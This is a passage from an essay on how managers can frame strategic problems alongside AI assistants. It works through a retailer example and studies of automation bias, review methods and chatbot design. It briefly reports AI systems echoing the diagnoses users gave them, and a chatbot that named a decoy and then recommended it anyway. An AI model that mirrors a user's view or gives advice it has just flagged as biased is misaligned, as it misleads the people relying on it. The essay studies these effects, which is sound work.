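In the human-first order, the manager writes a frame and then reads the model's. If both frames are right, the manager keeps a right frame. If only the manager's is right, the manager switches to the model's with probability 0.2. If only the model's is right, the manager adopts it with probability 0.7. If both are wrong, we assume the manager stays wrong. The table shows the results for three kinds of model.

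| Manager's frame | Model's frame | Model right in 0.6 of cases, independent | Model sees the manager's frame | Model right in 0.9 of cases, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.315 |
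| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Human-first total** | | **0.67** | **0.595** | **0.805** |
| **AI-first total** | | **0.64** | **0.64** | **0.91** |

With an independent model of moderate quality, thinking first succeeds with probability 0.67, compared with 0.64 otherwise. This small difference matters because strategic frames are worth a lot. For the retailer, the frame about leaving a business brings in 2 million a year more than the cost frame, so raising the chance of finding it by 3 percentage points is worth 60,000 a year on average. That would pay for many hours of the managers' time.

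In the next column, the model reads the manager's frame before giving its own. It is right with probability 0.9 when the manager is right, but only 0.3 when the manager is wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 0.6 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). But it is now usually wrong when the manager needs help, so the human-first total falls to 0.595, below the AI-first total. A manager who thinks carefully and then shows the model their frame could therefore do worse than one who simply asks the model first.

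In the last column, where an independent model is right in 90% of cases, the AI-first order does much better because a manager who thinks first will sometimes reject good corrections. This resembles the trial with doctors, where the AI alone outperformed doctors working without it.

If the other assumptions stay the same and an independent model is right with probability a, the AI-first total is a + 0.1 × (1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.9a. The human-first total is 0.5a + 0.4 × (1 − a) + 0.35a, or 0.4 + 0.45a. These are equal when a = 2/3, so thinking first gives the higher total when the model is right less than two-thirds of the time. The radiologists' figures gave the same threshold by coincidence.

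The result also depends on how willing people are to change their minds. Suppose the manager switches in only 5 percent of disagreements, as the radiologists did, whether or not the model is right. The total with the moderate, independent model is then:

0.30 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.505

That is hardly better than the manager's 0.5 without help. In this example, thinking first is worthwhile only if a manager who is wrong accepts at least 60 percent of right corrections.

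Two of the assumptions are especially doubtful. Managers and models learn from some of the same books and articles, so a problem that misleads one may also mislead the other, which makes the model's second opinion less useful. But two wrong frames that contradict each other might prompt the manager to look for a third. If that led to the right frame in a quarter of the cases where both were wrong, the human-first total would rise from 0.67 to 0.72. Nobody has measured these probabilities for strategic problems, so a firm cannot use the example to decide which order to use. In the example, though, the case for thinking first is strongest when the model is only moderately reliable and has not seen the manager's view.

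### Maier's rule

Long before language models, the psychologist Norman Maier studied what happens when a group hears a solution too soon. Yudkowsky's essay *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (2007) quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes's account of Maier's rule: "Do not propose solutions until the problem has been discussed as thoroughly as possible". According to Dawes, groups naturally start by proposing solutions and then discuss their merits, but people become attached to their own proposals and better ones never come up.

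Dawes adds that it is easy to show that the rule works where objectively good solutions exist, and describes an exercise that Maier devised. This support is uncertain because a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay looked for the passage in Dawes's book and for a matching publication by Maier and found neither, though the commenter admitted that the search was not exhaustive. It also may not apply to strategic problems, which seldom have solutions that everyone can recognise as good.

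Maier's own review, *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (Maier, 1967), is a firmer source. It reports research on leaderless groups of three or four people. The researchers scored each proposed solution by subtracting the number of comments against it from the number for it. The first solution to reach +15 became the group's choice about 85 percent of the time, regardless of its quality. Better solutions that came up later had little chance of serious consideration. A few determined people could push a solution past +15, because the score counted comments rather than supporters.

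A language model's well-written list of savings could draw approving remarks in the same way before anyone mentions the new product line, though Maier's groups reacted only to one another's ideas.

Maier writes that both the quality of a solution and people's acceptance of it improve when a discussion leader separates the stages of problem solving and holds back talk of solutions. He also observes that people who disagree about solutions have often been trying to solve different problems. He is summarizing experiments that he and his colleagues ran, so his account is not an independent test of the rule.

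One of those experiments suggests an easy extra step. Groups with untrained leaders found a solution and then had to find a second one, which tended to be better. Maier explains that the dominant member stopped dominating the discussion after winning the argument over the first solution. A team could likewise ask for a second frame after agreeing on one, whether the first came from a colleague or a model.

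People find the rule hard to follow because solutions come to mind involuntarily. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay passed on advice from a training course to write each solution down, use it to examine the problem, and carry on. This keeps the idea without letting it take over the discussion.

### Writing alone before talking

Maier's rule delays solutions but still lets the first speaker influence how everyone else sees the problem. The nominal group technique deals with this by having people sit together and write down their ideas in silence before they talk. They then share their ideas in turn, as in the inquiry procedure that Baer and colleagues recommend, and finally rank them privately.

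Another invented calculation shows the possible benefit. Suppose five managers each independently have a 0.3 chance of thinking that the new product line might be the problem. If they write separately, the chance that at least one of them lists it is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. If they first read a model's account of rising costs, and this cuts each person's chance to 0.1, the chance that anyone lists it falls to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41, though the group may still seem to offer five separate opinions.

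The advantage is smaller if the managers think alike, since five purchasing experts may all write about suppliers. Listing an idea also doesn't mean the group will take it seriously. Maier reports that even correct minority opinions had little influence in groups without a leader. He found that a leader could improve the result by protecting the person who held a minority opinion. A team should therefore agree beforehand to discuss every frame on the list, including any that only one person wrote down.

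### A human-first procedure

Together, these findings suggest the following procedure for a strategic problem:

1. Collect the symptoms and the relevant facts. Write down any solutions that come up, but do not discuss them yet.
2. Write a frame alone, and add what evidence would show it to be wrong.
3. Have colleagues do the same separately before anyone reads theirs out.
4. Give the model the facts but none of the frames. Ask it for several possible causes and the evidence for each, and leave solutions until later.
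5. Compare all the frames, and look for facts that would distinguish between them.

The second step can expose a mistake before anyone consults a model. Suppose one of the retailer's managers writes, "Our costs are too high. This would be wrong if costs had risen by much less than profit has fallen." Profit has fallen by 6 million and costs have risen by 2 million, so two-thirds of the fall still needs an explanation. The manager already knew both figures but had no reason to compare them before writing down a test. Stating the test in advance also makes a frame easier to give up, because its author has already said what would justify doing so.

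In the fourth step, the managers can reveal their frame even if they leave out the sentence "we think costs are the problem". A question about how to save money implies it, and so does a message that contains only supplier invoices. The managers should include the facts from everyone's notes, particularly those that don't fit the most popular frame. They should also start a new conversation and turn off any feature that lets the assistant draw on earlier ones. Asking the model to disregard the managers' opinion is a poor substitute for leaving it out, since the doctors' AI was given such an instruction and still repeated their diagnoses.

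Once the model has given its own frames, the managers can show it theirs and ask for criticism. Because its first answer is on record, they can see whether it changes that answer to match their frames. The written notes also let them compare their original frames with the model's.

The procedure takes time, which can be a problem when people have little of it. Among the participants who wrote essays on polluted water, those who did worst had 10 minutes and could not use the chatbot until the last third of that time. A manager in a hurry can wait less, spending one minute writing a single sentence before asking the model. Zhi and colleagues did not test so short a delay, so their 10-minute result is not evidence against it. Most strategic problems can wait a day, which leaves time to write something down first.

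Starting with the model may still be better for someone who knows nothing about the subject, or for a firm whose model has proved much more reliable than its managers on similar problems. Few firms can currently tell whether their model is more reliable on strategic problems, because they don't record what anyone thought the problem was before the decision. A firm that records both its managers' frames and the model's could check after a few years which had been right more often. Strategic results are slow and ambiguous, so the answer would be rough, but it would give the firm a better basis for deciding whether to start with its managers or the model.

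## Reviewing an AI-generated frame critically

A reader who checks each statement in the retailer's cost frame will find no error, because the problem is that the frame omits the new product line. To notice the omission, the reader has to think of another cause without being prompted, even though the AI seemed to have made that work unnecessary.

An experiment with pictures of meals suggests how much an AI's omission can mislead people. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested substitutes, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers made it miss the main source of carbohydrate, so it recommended replacing an ingredient that contained little. People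 found the right ingredient in 49 percent of these questions without the AI, but in only 8 percent with its suggestions and explanations, even though the picture showed the ingredient the AI had missed.

Conceptual mistakes may also be harder to notice than calculation errors. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people discuss mathematics problems with two chatbots that played fellow students. "Alice" understood the concepts but made arithmetic errors, while "Charlie" calculated accurately but misapplied the concepts. Participants rated Alice more harshly on nearly every quality, including competence and trustworthiness. The researchers suggest that people notice a wrong sum more easily than a misapplied concept. A wrong frame is a conceptual mistake, even if every figure in it is correct.

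### Trained physicians and planted errors

Professional knowledge and AI training do not reliably protect people from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside ordinary medical sources. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases for 22 of the physicians, and gave the other 22 the unchanged recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

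| | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, far more than chance would normally produce. They understate the harm in the cases that contained errors, because half of the second group's cases had none. If physicians did equally well on sound advice in both groups, the whole 14.4-point gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the cases with errors, and accuracy in those cases was about 62 percent (90.5 − 2 × 14.4). So the physicians apparently diagnosed many of these cases correctly despite the errors, but missed far more diagnoses than they would have with sound advice.

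Every group in the trial had ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also cannot show whether the course helped, since everyone took it.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 percent correctly.

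A warning about the specific case can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score with a red, amber or green light. The score averaged ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

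The trial tested both aids together, so it does not show which one helped. The researchers also supplied the errors, and another model may easily recognise an error that no model would have made. If several models give the same conventional view of a business problem, as the seven models in the "trendslop" study often did, they could all approve a wrong frame.

### Considering the opposite

A person without such a warning has to find reasons for doubt. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that contradict their current beliefs. In two experiments, they studied how people judge new evidence about a social issue and how people test an impression of someone's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, and others saw materials that made the opposite more noticeable.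 Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased did. A person who already feels fair may not know how to follow that instruction, whereas "consider the opposite" describes a specific task.

In the experiment on social issues, participants asked themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. The retailer's managers could similarly ask whether they would have accepted the model's explanation if it had been the new product line, with equally thin evidence.

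Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the method on numerical anchors. They argue that anchoring occurs because a suggested number makes facts that fit it easier to recall. Listing reasons why the number is inappropriate should therefore bring other facts to mind. In their first study, experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by an anchor when they listed arguments against it. In the second, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive, so the arguments reduced the anchor's influence but did not eliminate it.

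Participants in these experiments received an instruction tied to the question they were answering, whereas someone taught the general advice would have to remember it months later, when they read a convincing frame. A firm could address this by including the instruction as a question on the form that accompanies every proposal.

Unlike numbers, frames also have no obvious opposite. Negating "our costs are too high" gives "our costs are not too high", which doesn't point the reviewer to other possible causes, such as the new product line. The reviewer therefore needs to ask a second question, such as "If costs had not changed at all, what else could have reduced our profit?"

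### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Firms can also assign someone else to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one person or group presents a plan and the reasons for it, and another criticises both as strongly as possible without having to offer an alternative. The first side then revises the plan, and the exchange continues until the plan withstands the criticism or the first side drops it.

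Dialectical inquiry requires an alternative plan. One group writes down the assumptions behind its plan. A second group reverses the important ones and builds the best plan it can on the reversed assumptions. The two groups debate, agree on which assumptions hold, and then make a new plan. At the retailer, one assumption behind the cost frame is that the new line deserves more time. Reversing it would lead the second group to propose closing the line.

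The evidence favours devil's advocacy over dialectical inquiry, although dialectical inquiry looks better suited to frames because a devil's advocate can show that a frame is weak without suggesting a replacement. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than ordinary expert advice, but it found no equally clear advantage for dialectical inquiry. Most of these experiments gave people a case that already stated the problem, so they are a better guide to how the methods affect decisions than to how they affect problem formulation.

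*Thinking with Many Minds* (Park, Maciejovsky and Puranam, 2025) cites research in which opposing views led people to look for more information and consider more strategies. The opposition may need to be sincere. Charlan Nemeth, who led much of that research, later found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who played devil's advocate. A buyer who has seen customers return the new products may therefore be more useful than a colleague who has to invent objections.

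A language model can act as devil's advocate so that no employee has to risk their career by doing it. Chiang and colleagues tested this kind of chatbot in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions with recommendations from an AI model while a chatbot based on a language model argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. The researchers found some evidence that chatbots that challenged the recommendation helped groups rely on it more appropriately, usually without adding much to their workload. The groups were judging recommendations, so the study did not test whether such a chatbot could point out a cause that everyone had missed.

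### The premortem

In a premortem, a method associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader describes the team's plan and asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed disastrously. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They read these out in turn, and the team changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. The method makes criticism socially easier, since a person who names a weakness is doing what the leader asked.

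Part of the support for the premortem comes from an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened than when they treated it as only possible. In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. Neither result shows that people make better decisions afterwards. More reasons may include more bad ones, and lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident.

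An ordinary premortem might also miss the retailer's mistake. If the managers imagined that the savings programme had failed, they would probably write that suppliers refused to lower their prices or that good staff left. Those answers explain why the plan might not work, but the cost frame is wrong even if the plan works perfectly. A reviewer could change the premise: "The programme saved as much as we hoped, and our profit is still 4 million below what it used to be. Why?" This version is untested, but it rules out answers such as difficult suppliers and directs attention to the frame instead of the plan's execution.

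### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses for intelligence analysts who settle too early on one explanation. In a simplified form, it has five steps:

1. List all plausible explanations, preferably with people who see the matter differently.
2. List the evidence, including evidence that one would expect to find but that is missing.
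3. Make a table with explanations across the top and evidence down the side, and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.
4. Set aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well, since it cannot help to choose between them.
5. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, and write down what future evidence would change the conclusion.

In theory, this corrects the habit of looking for supporting evidence. Higher supplier prices seem to confirm the retailer's cost frame, but the table would show that they are equally consistent with the view that the new line caused most of the loss.

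Tests of the full method have been disappointing. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked 50 intelligence analysts to estimate the probabilities of several hypotheses. Analysts trained in the method and told to use it were no more accurate than the others. Averaging several analysts' answers did improve accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues, the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis.

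A possible reason is that the method involves counting pieces of evidence without weighing them properly. One decisive fact can matter more than ten weak ones, and several items in the table may come from the same source. The researchers in the 2018 test also gave the analysts their hypotheses, so the result counts against the method as a way of weighing explanations, but not against its first step, listing rival explanations. That step matters most when reviewing a frame. Managers could keep it, along with the search for evidence that distinguishes between the explanations, and leave out the scoring.

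### Cognitive forcing functions

Any of these methods fails if people skip it. A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a task that makes the person think before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested three in their experiment with meals:

- People saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- People chose an answer alone and could change it after seeing the suggestion.
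- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

When the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate, people who had one of these steps found it in 27 percent of questions, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the suggestion and explanation at once. The share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64 to 48 percent. People without AI still did much better, at 49 percent. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another.

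Over all questions, forcing people to think made almost no difference. They found the right ingredient in 57 percent of cases with a forcing function and 56 percent without one. Because the AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions, these averages imply roughly how people did when it was right:

- Without a forcing function: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72
- With a forcing function: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

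So the extra step lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time (5/24). For a strategic frame, however, one kind of mistake may do more harm than the other. If wrongly doubting a good frame causes a day's delay and wrongly accepting a bad one costs 2 million a year, the extra step is worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

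Two other findings show the method's limits. The better people did with a design when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to trust and like it. The benefits were also greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. On questions where the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute in 11 percent of cases with forcing and 2 percent without. For everyone else the figures were 6 and 3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a firm adds a compulsory step, the employees who benefit most may therefore be those who would have been more careful anyway.

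Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied forcing functions in the review of long texts written with generative AI, a task far from picking an ingredient. Each of 214 participants reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, such as an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each piece, GPT-4o had written a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft: one had a wrong step, one was missing a step and one had irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the forcing function for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

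The researchers compared two kinds of critical thinking. Argument analysis means finding the premises behind a conclusion, so one group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Hypothesis testing means considering what would follow if something were different, so another group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

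People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often, a significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed significantly from people who had no forcing function, so the claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" overstates this result. Answering both questions gave no additional protection, yet participants rated that combination most helpful. A team's impression of which review method works may therefore be unreliable.

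The paper's appendix makes the result less certain. In a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and tasks, the people who looked for assumptions were the least accurate, at 33 percent, compared with 52 percent for those without a forcing function. This is the opposite of the main result. The outcome may have been coded backwards, because the same model also makes the tasks with errors look easier than those without, which again contradicts the main analysis. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment only weakly supports asking about assumptions.

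The interviews that accompanied the experiment include a case in which the question worked. One participant skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a particular step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that was not in the source material. The question could expose an omission in a frame in the same way. For example, a plan that begins with "renegotiate supplier contracts" assumes that the retailer lost its profit in the part of the business those suppliers serve. Once the managers write that assumption down, they can check it.

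### Asking for rival frames or a debate

A language model can also supply alternative frames. Park, Maciejovsky and Puranam propose "synthetic deliberation", in which the model simulates a discussion among several characters with different views of a problem. They argue that people need to keep conflicting views apart long enough to explore each one, and then combine them. Both are hard to do in one's head, because working memory is limited and people prefer evidence that fits what they believe. A written debate helps the reader do both.

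The paper demonstrates simulated debate with a company deciding whether to invest in green technology. One executive cares about shareholders, another about moral obligations to the environment, and a third doubts that the technology works. The user can set how far the characters try to reconcile their views. As evidence that watching a debate could help, the paper cites research in which students learned complex ideas better from a dialogue than from a monologue. It does not compare decisions made with and without the debate, so the benefit for strategic problems remains a hypothesis.

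A debate also contains only the views someone put into it. The green technology case came with its three positions. If the retailer's managers asked for a debate between a purchasing director and a marketing director, the characters might argue at length about suppliers and advertising without either questioning the new product line.

The experiment by Kumar and colleagues partly tests whether arguments between flawed advisers help. In one group, either Alice or Charlie gave a solution to each problem, and the other pointed out its error and offered an alternative. In another, a tutor joined them and sorted out who was right. Afterwards, participants solved similar problems alone.

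| Help during the lesson | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Alice and Charlie | 48% |
| Tutor | 59% |
| Tutor, Alice and Charlie | 65% |

The difference between 48 and 42 percent was not significant, but both groups with a tutor did significantly better than people without help. Adding the two flawed students to the tutor made no significant difference. Only 315 of the 614 people recruited passed the researchers' checks, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it suggests that a debate is much more useful when someone can tell which side is right. Managers have no such tutor for strategic problems, so they have to find facts that show which side is right.

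### Whether one model's frames are independent

Several frames from one model are worth less than the same number from independent sources. Suppose a model names the right cause in 30 percent of problems. If five answers were independent, the chance that at least one contained the right cause would be about 0.83, as it was for the five managers writing separately. But suppose instead that the model never thinks of the right cause in half of all problems and names it 60 percent of the time in the other half. Its average is still 30 percent (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6), yet the chance that five answers include the right cause is:

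0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5) = 0.49

Asking a hundred times would not raise it above 0.5. The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often current models have such blind spots in business problems. Asking for five different causes in one message should produce more variety than asking the same question five times, since the model can avoid repeating itself, but it still works from the same facts and training.

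Giving assistants different roles may help a little. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had people write essays alone, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles and came from different model families. Both kinds of help improved the essays, but ideas varied more from writer to writer with the pair than with the single assistant. The pair differed in several ways, so the roles may not have caused the added variety. The essays were also about what schools should teach, and it is easier to get varied essays on that topic than a correct diagnosis that a model would normally miss.

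Giving the model different information is probably more effective than giving it different roles. The retailer could include the supplier invoices in one conversation and the records of returned goods in another. The returns records would make the model more likely to mention the new products, whatever role it was playing. Managers should treat frames based on the same facts as variations of one opinion, and should not count agreement among them as independent support.

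### Reviewing the retailer's cost frame

Suppose the retailer's managers have written their own frames and then get one from a model, "Profit fell because costs are too high." They have already compared the rise in costs with the fall in profit and found that costs don't explain all of it, but they don't yet know what else contributed. They ask what the model's frame assumes, and write down that the whole fall happened in the established business. Then they ask what else could have reduced profit if costs had not changed, and somebody suggests the new product line.

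To decide between the frames, they need a figure that each one predicts differently, which here is profit by product line. Total profit doesn't help because every frame has to account for the same 4 million.

| Profit in millions | Established business | New product line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 | – | 10 |
| This year, if costs explain the whole fall | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| This year, if the new line explains the whole fall | 10 | −6 | 4 |
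| This year, actual result | 8 | −4 | 4 |

The managers should fill in the middle two rows before they ask for the actual figures. Otherwise almost any result could seem to support the frame they already prefer. A manager who believed in the cost frame could see that 8 million was lower than last year's 10 million and take that as confirmation. If the manager had already written down the prediction of 4 million, they could compare it with the 8 million and see that costs explain only a third of the fall.

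The actual row rules out both simple explanations and supports the combined frame from the beginning of the example. It also shows the managers where to start, because the new line accounts for twice as much of the loss as the rise in costs does.

They should check one more assumption before closing the line. Accountants often charge each product line a share of common expenses, such as head office rent, which the firm would still have to pay after the closure. If 3 of the 4 million were of this kind, closing the line would recover only 1 million, and the savings programme would be worth more. In this example, closing the line would in fact eliminate the whole loss, but a manager who assumed this from the reported figure would have accepted the accountants' frame without reviewing it.

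## How an AI assistant should respond when asked to frame a problem

Many people will ask an assistant about a problem without first writing down their own frame, and will review the reply only briefly. For them, the form of the reply matters as much as their own habits. Suppose a manager at the retailer asks, "Why are our profits falling?" They give the profit for both years and mention the higher supplier prices and the new product line, but have no breakdown of profit at hand. An assistant could reply in at least four ways.

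| Kind of reply | Sample |
|---|---|
| Confident diagnosis | "Higher supplier prices are squeezing your margins. Renegotiate your largest contracts and cut slow-selling stock." |
| Question about the user's view | "Before I answer, what do you think the cause is, and why?" |
| Rival frames with evidence | "Your costs may have risen, the new line may be losing money, or you may have fewer customers. Profit by product line and customer numbers would show which." |
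| Recommended frame with a test | "I would start with supplier costs. That assumes the new line roughly broke even. If it lost a million or more, I am wrong, so check its accounts first." |

A confident diagnosis gives a manager with no ideas somewhere to start, and when it is right, no other reply is faster. In this case it explains a third of the fall and gives the manager no reason to look for what caused the rest, so it encourages premature framing.

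Asking for the manager's view keeps the AI's frame from replacing one that the manager could have formed alone. But if the manager answers in the same conversation, the AI reads that frame before writing its own, and the doctors' AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues tended to repeat the diagnoses it had read. The AI would avoid this by asking the manager to write down an explanation but not send it yet. The manager can then compare that explanation with a reply it did not influence.

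Rival frames help the manager avoid missing the cause if the cause is on the list. But the manager may assume the list is complete, or pick whichever explanation already seemed right. Greater breadth did not clearly improve forecasts in the trial by Kanis and colleagues, so the evidence in this reply is probably more useful than the number of frames.

The table's recommended frame is wrong because it is the cost frame again. But a manager who follows the advice will look at the new line's accounts and find the 4 million loss. The reply fails if the manager skips this check, or if the model proposes a test that a wrong frame would also pass, such as whether supplier invoices have gone up.

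### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that asks

Researchers do not seem to have compared these four replies on a business problem. The nearest large test is BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). BIT is the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company. In August 2025 it gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US a series of short decisions, each meant to trigger a known bias. Some people worked alone. Others had to send at least one message to a chatbot before each answer. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and came in two versions:

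- The standard chatbot could help in full and give its best guess.
- The reflective chatbot had instructions to withhold answers and ask questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

Four of the tasks had a measurable bias:

- **Anchoring.** People said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated it.
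- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver took the route that makes drivers late less often (11 percent of the time, compared with 15), and either arrived on time or got stuck. People chose a route for the next trip.
- **Sunk costs.** A club had paid either 30 or 300 for a hotel room, with no refund, when a library offered a better room free. People chose a room.
- **Decoy effect.** People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a dearer one with print and online access. Half also saw a print-only subscription at the higher price, which was plainly worse value.

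The table shows how far each bias moved people's answers. The reflective chatbot figures and all the decoy figures are calculated from BIT's regression table.

| Task | Effect of the bias | No chatbot | Standard chatbot | Reflective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rise in the median estimate after the high number | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Outcome bias | More people choosing the worse route after bad luck | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
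| Sunk costs | More people keeping the hotel room after paying 300 | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Decoy effect | Fewer people choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

The standard chatbot significantly reduced three of the four biases and significantly increased the fourth, the decoy effect. The reflective chatbot did not significantly change any of them.

The tasks favoured plain answers, so this result is weaker support for them than it looks. With the standard chatbot, the median estimate of daily births after the low number was between about 8,800 and 10,500, depending on the analysis. The correct figure is about 9,900, and the model probably supplied it. The reflective chatbot had to withhold that figure, so its poor result is little evidence about whether questions make people think. A strategic problem has no correct frame that a model could look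 up.

In user tests of the decoy task, BIT found that the standard chatbot could recognise the print-only subscription as a decoy, explain that it pushes people towards the more expensive bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the logical choice. An assistant could likewise warn the retailer against jumping to cost cuts and then recommend cost cuts, so a warning about a bias is not evidence that the advice following it is free of that bias.

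The reflective chatbot had one clear success, in a fifth task about a runaway train. People judged whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching the train to another track or by pushing a man in front of it. Those who used the reflective chatbot judged the two cases more alike, possibly because its questions made them notice the similarities. This consistency would help a manager who demands strong proof that the new line is failing but accepts weak proof about suppliers, although it would not make either judgement correct.

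When BIT took the chatbots away and asked new decoy and sunk-cost questions, people who had used either one were as biased as people who had not. A few minutes of good questions from an assistant are therefore unlikely to improve how its user thinks next time.

Participants were also more likely to give up when they had to use a chatbot. Without one, 94 percent finished, compared with 70 percent with the standard version and 65 percent with the reflective one. The median time rose from six minutes to almost ten. The results could be misleading if the people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

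### What asking first adds, and what it costs

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested the question-first reply more directly. The study used six chatbots with "friction", a deliberate obstacle built into each exchange. One made users write a tentative answer before it replied. Another responded only with questions. Each of 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power, one with each of the six chatbots, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one with no AI. They later tried to recall what they had written.

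| | ChatGPT | Own answer first | Questions only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of ownership (1 to 5) | 2.00 | 3.04 | 4.25 | 4.71 |
| Share of own text recalled | 38% | No significant gain | 78% | 88% |

Writing an answer first gave people more ownership, but it was the only one of the six obstacles that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest this was because the chatbot could still turn users' ideas into nearly finished prose, which they could adopt without much thought. A manager who types one sentence about suppliers and gets back a polished page has technically answered first but done little thinking. The assistant would do better to reply with something the manager needs to respond to, such as a fact that the manager's view does not explain.

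All six obstacles made the work feel harder and take longer than it did with ChatGPT. With the chatbot that only asked questions, the average time rose from about three minutes to about six. Writing with no AI was faster on average than writing with any of the six, and people felt more ownership and remembered more. So if the aim is only for managers to own and remember their frame, they could write it without AI. A question from the assistant is worth the extra time and effort when it brings up something the manager would have missed.

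The study did not measure the quality of the paragraphs or plant errors in the chatbots' replies, so it cannot show whether friction reduces over-reliance. People who assemble a text themselves may remember it better even if it is wrong.

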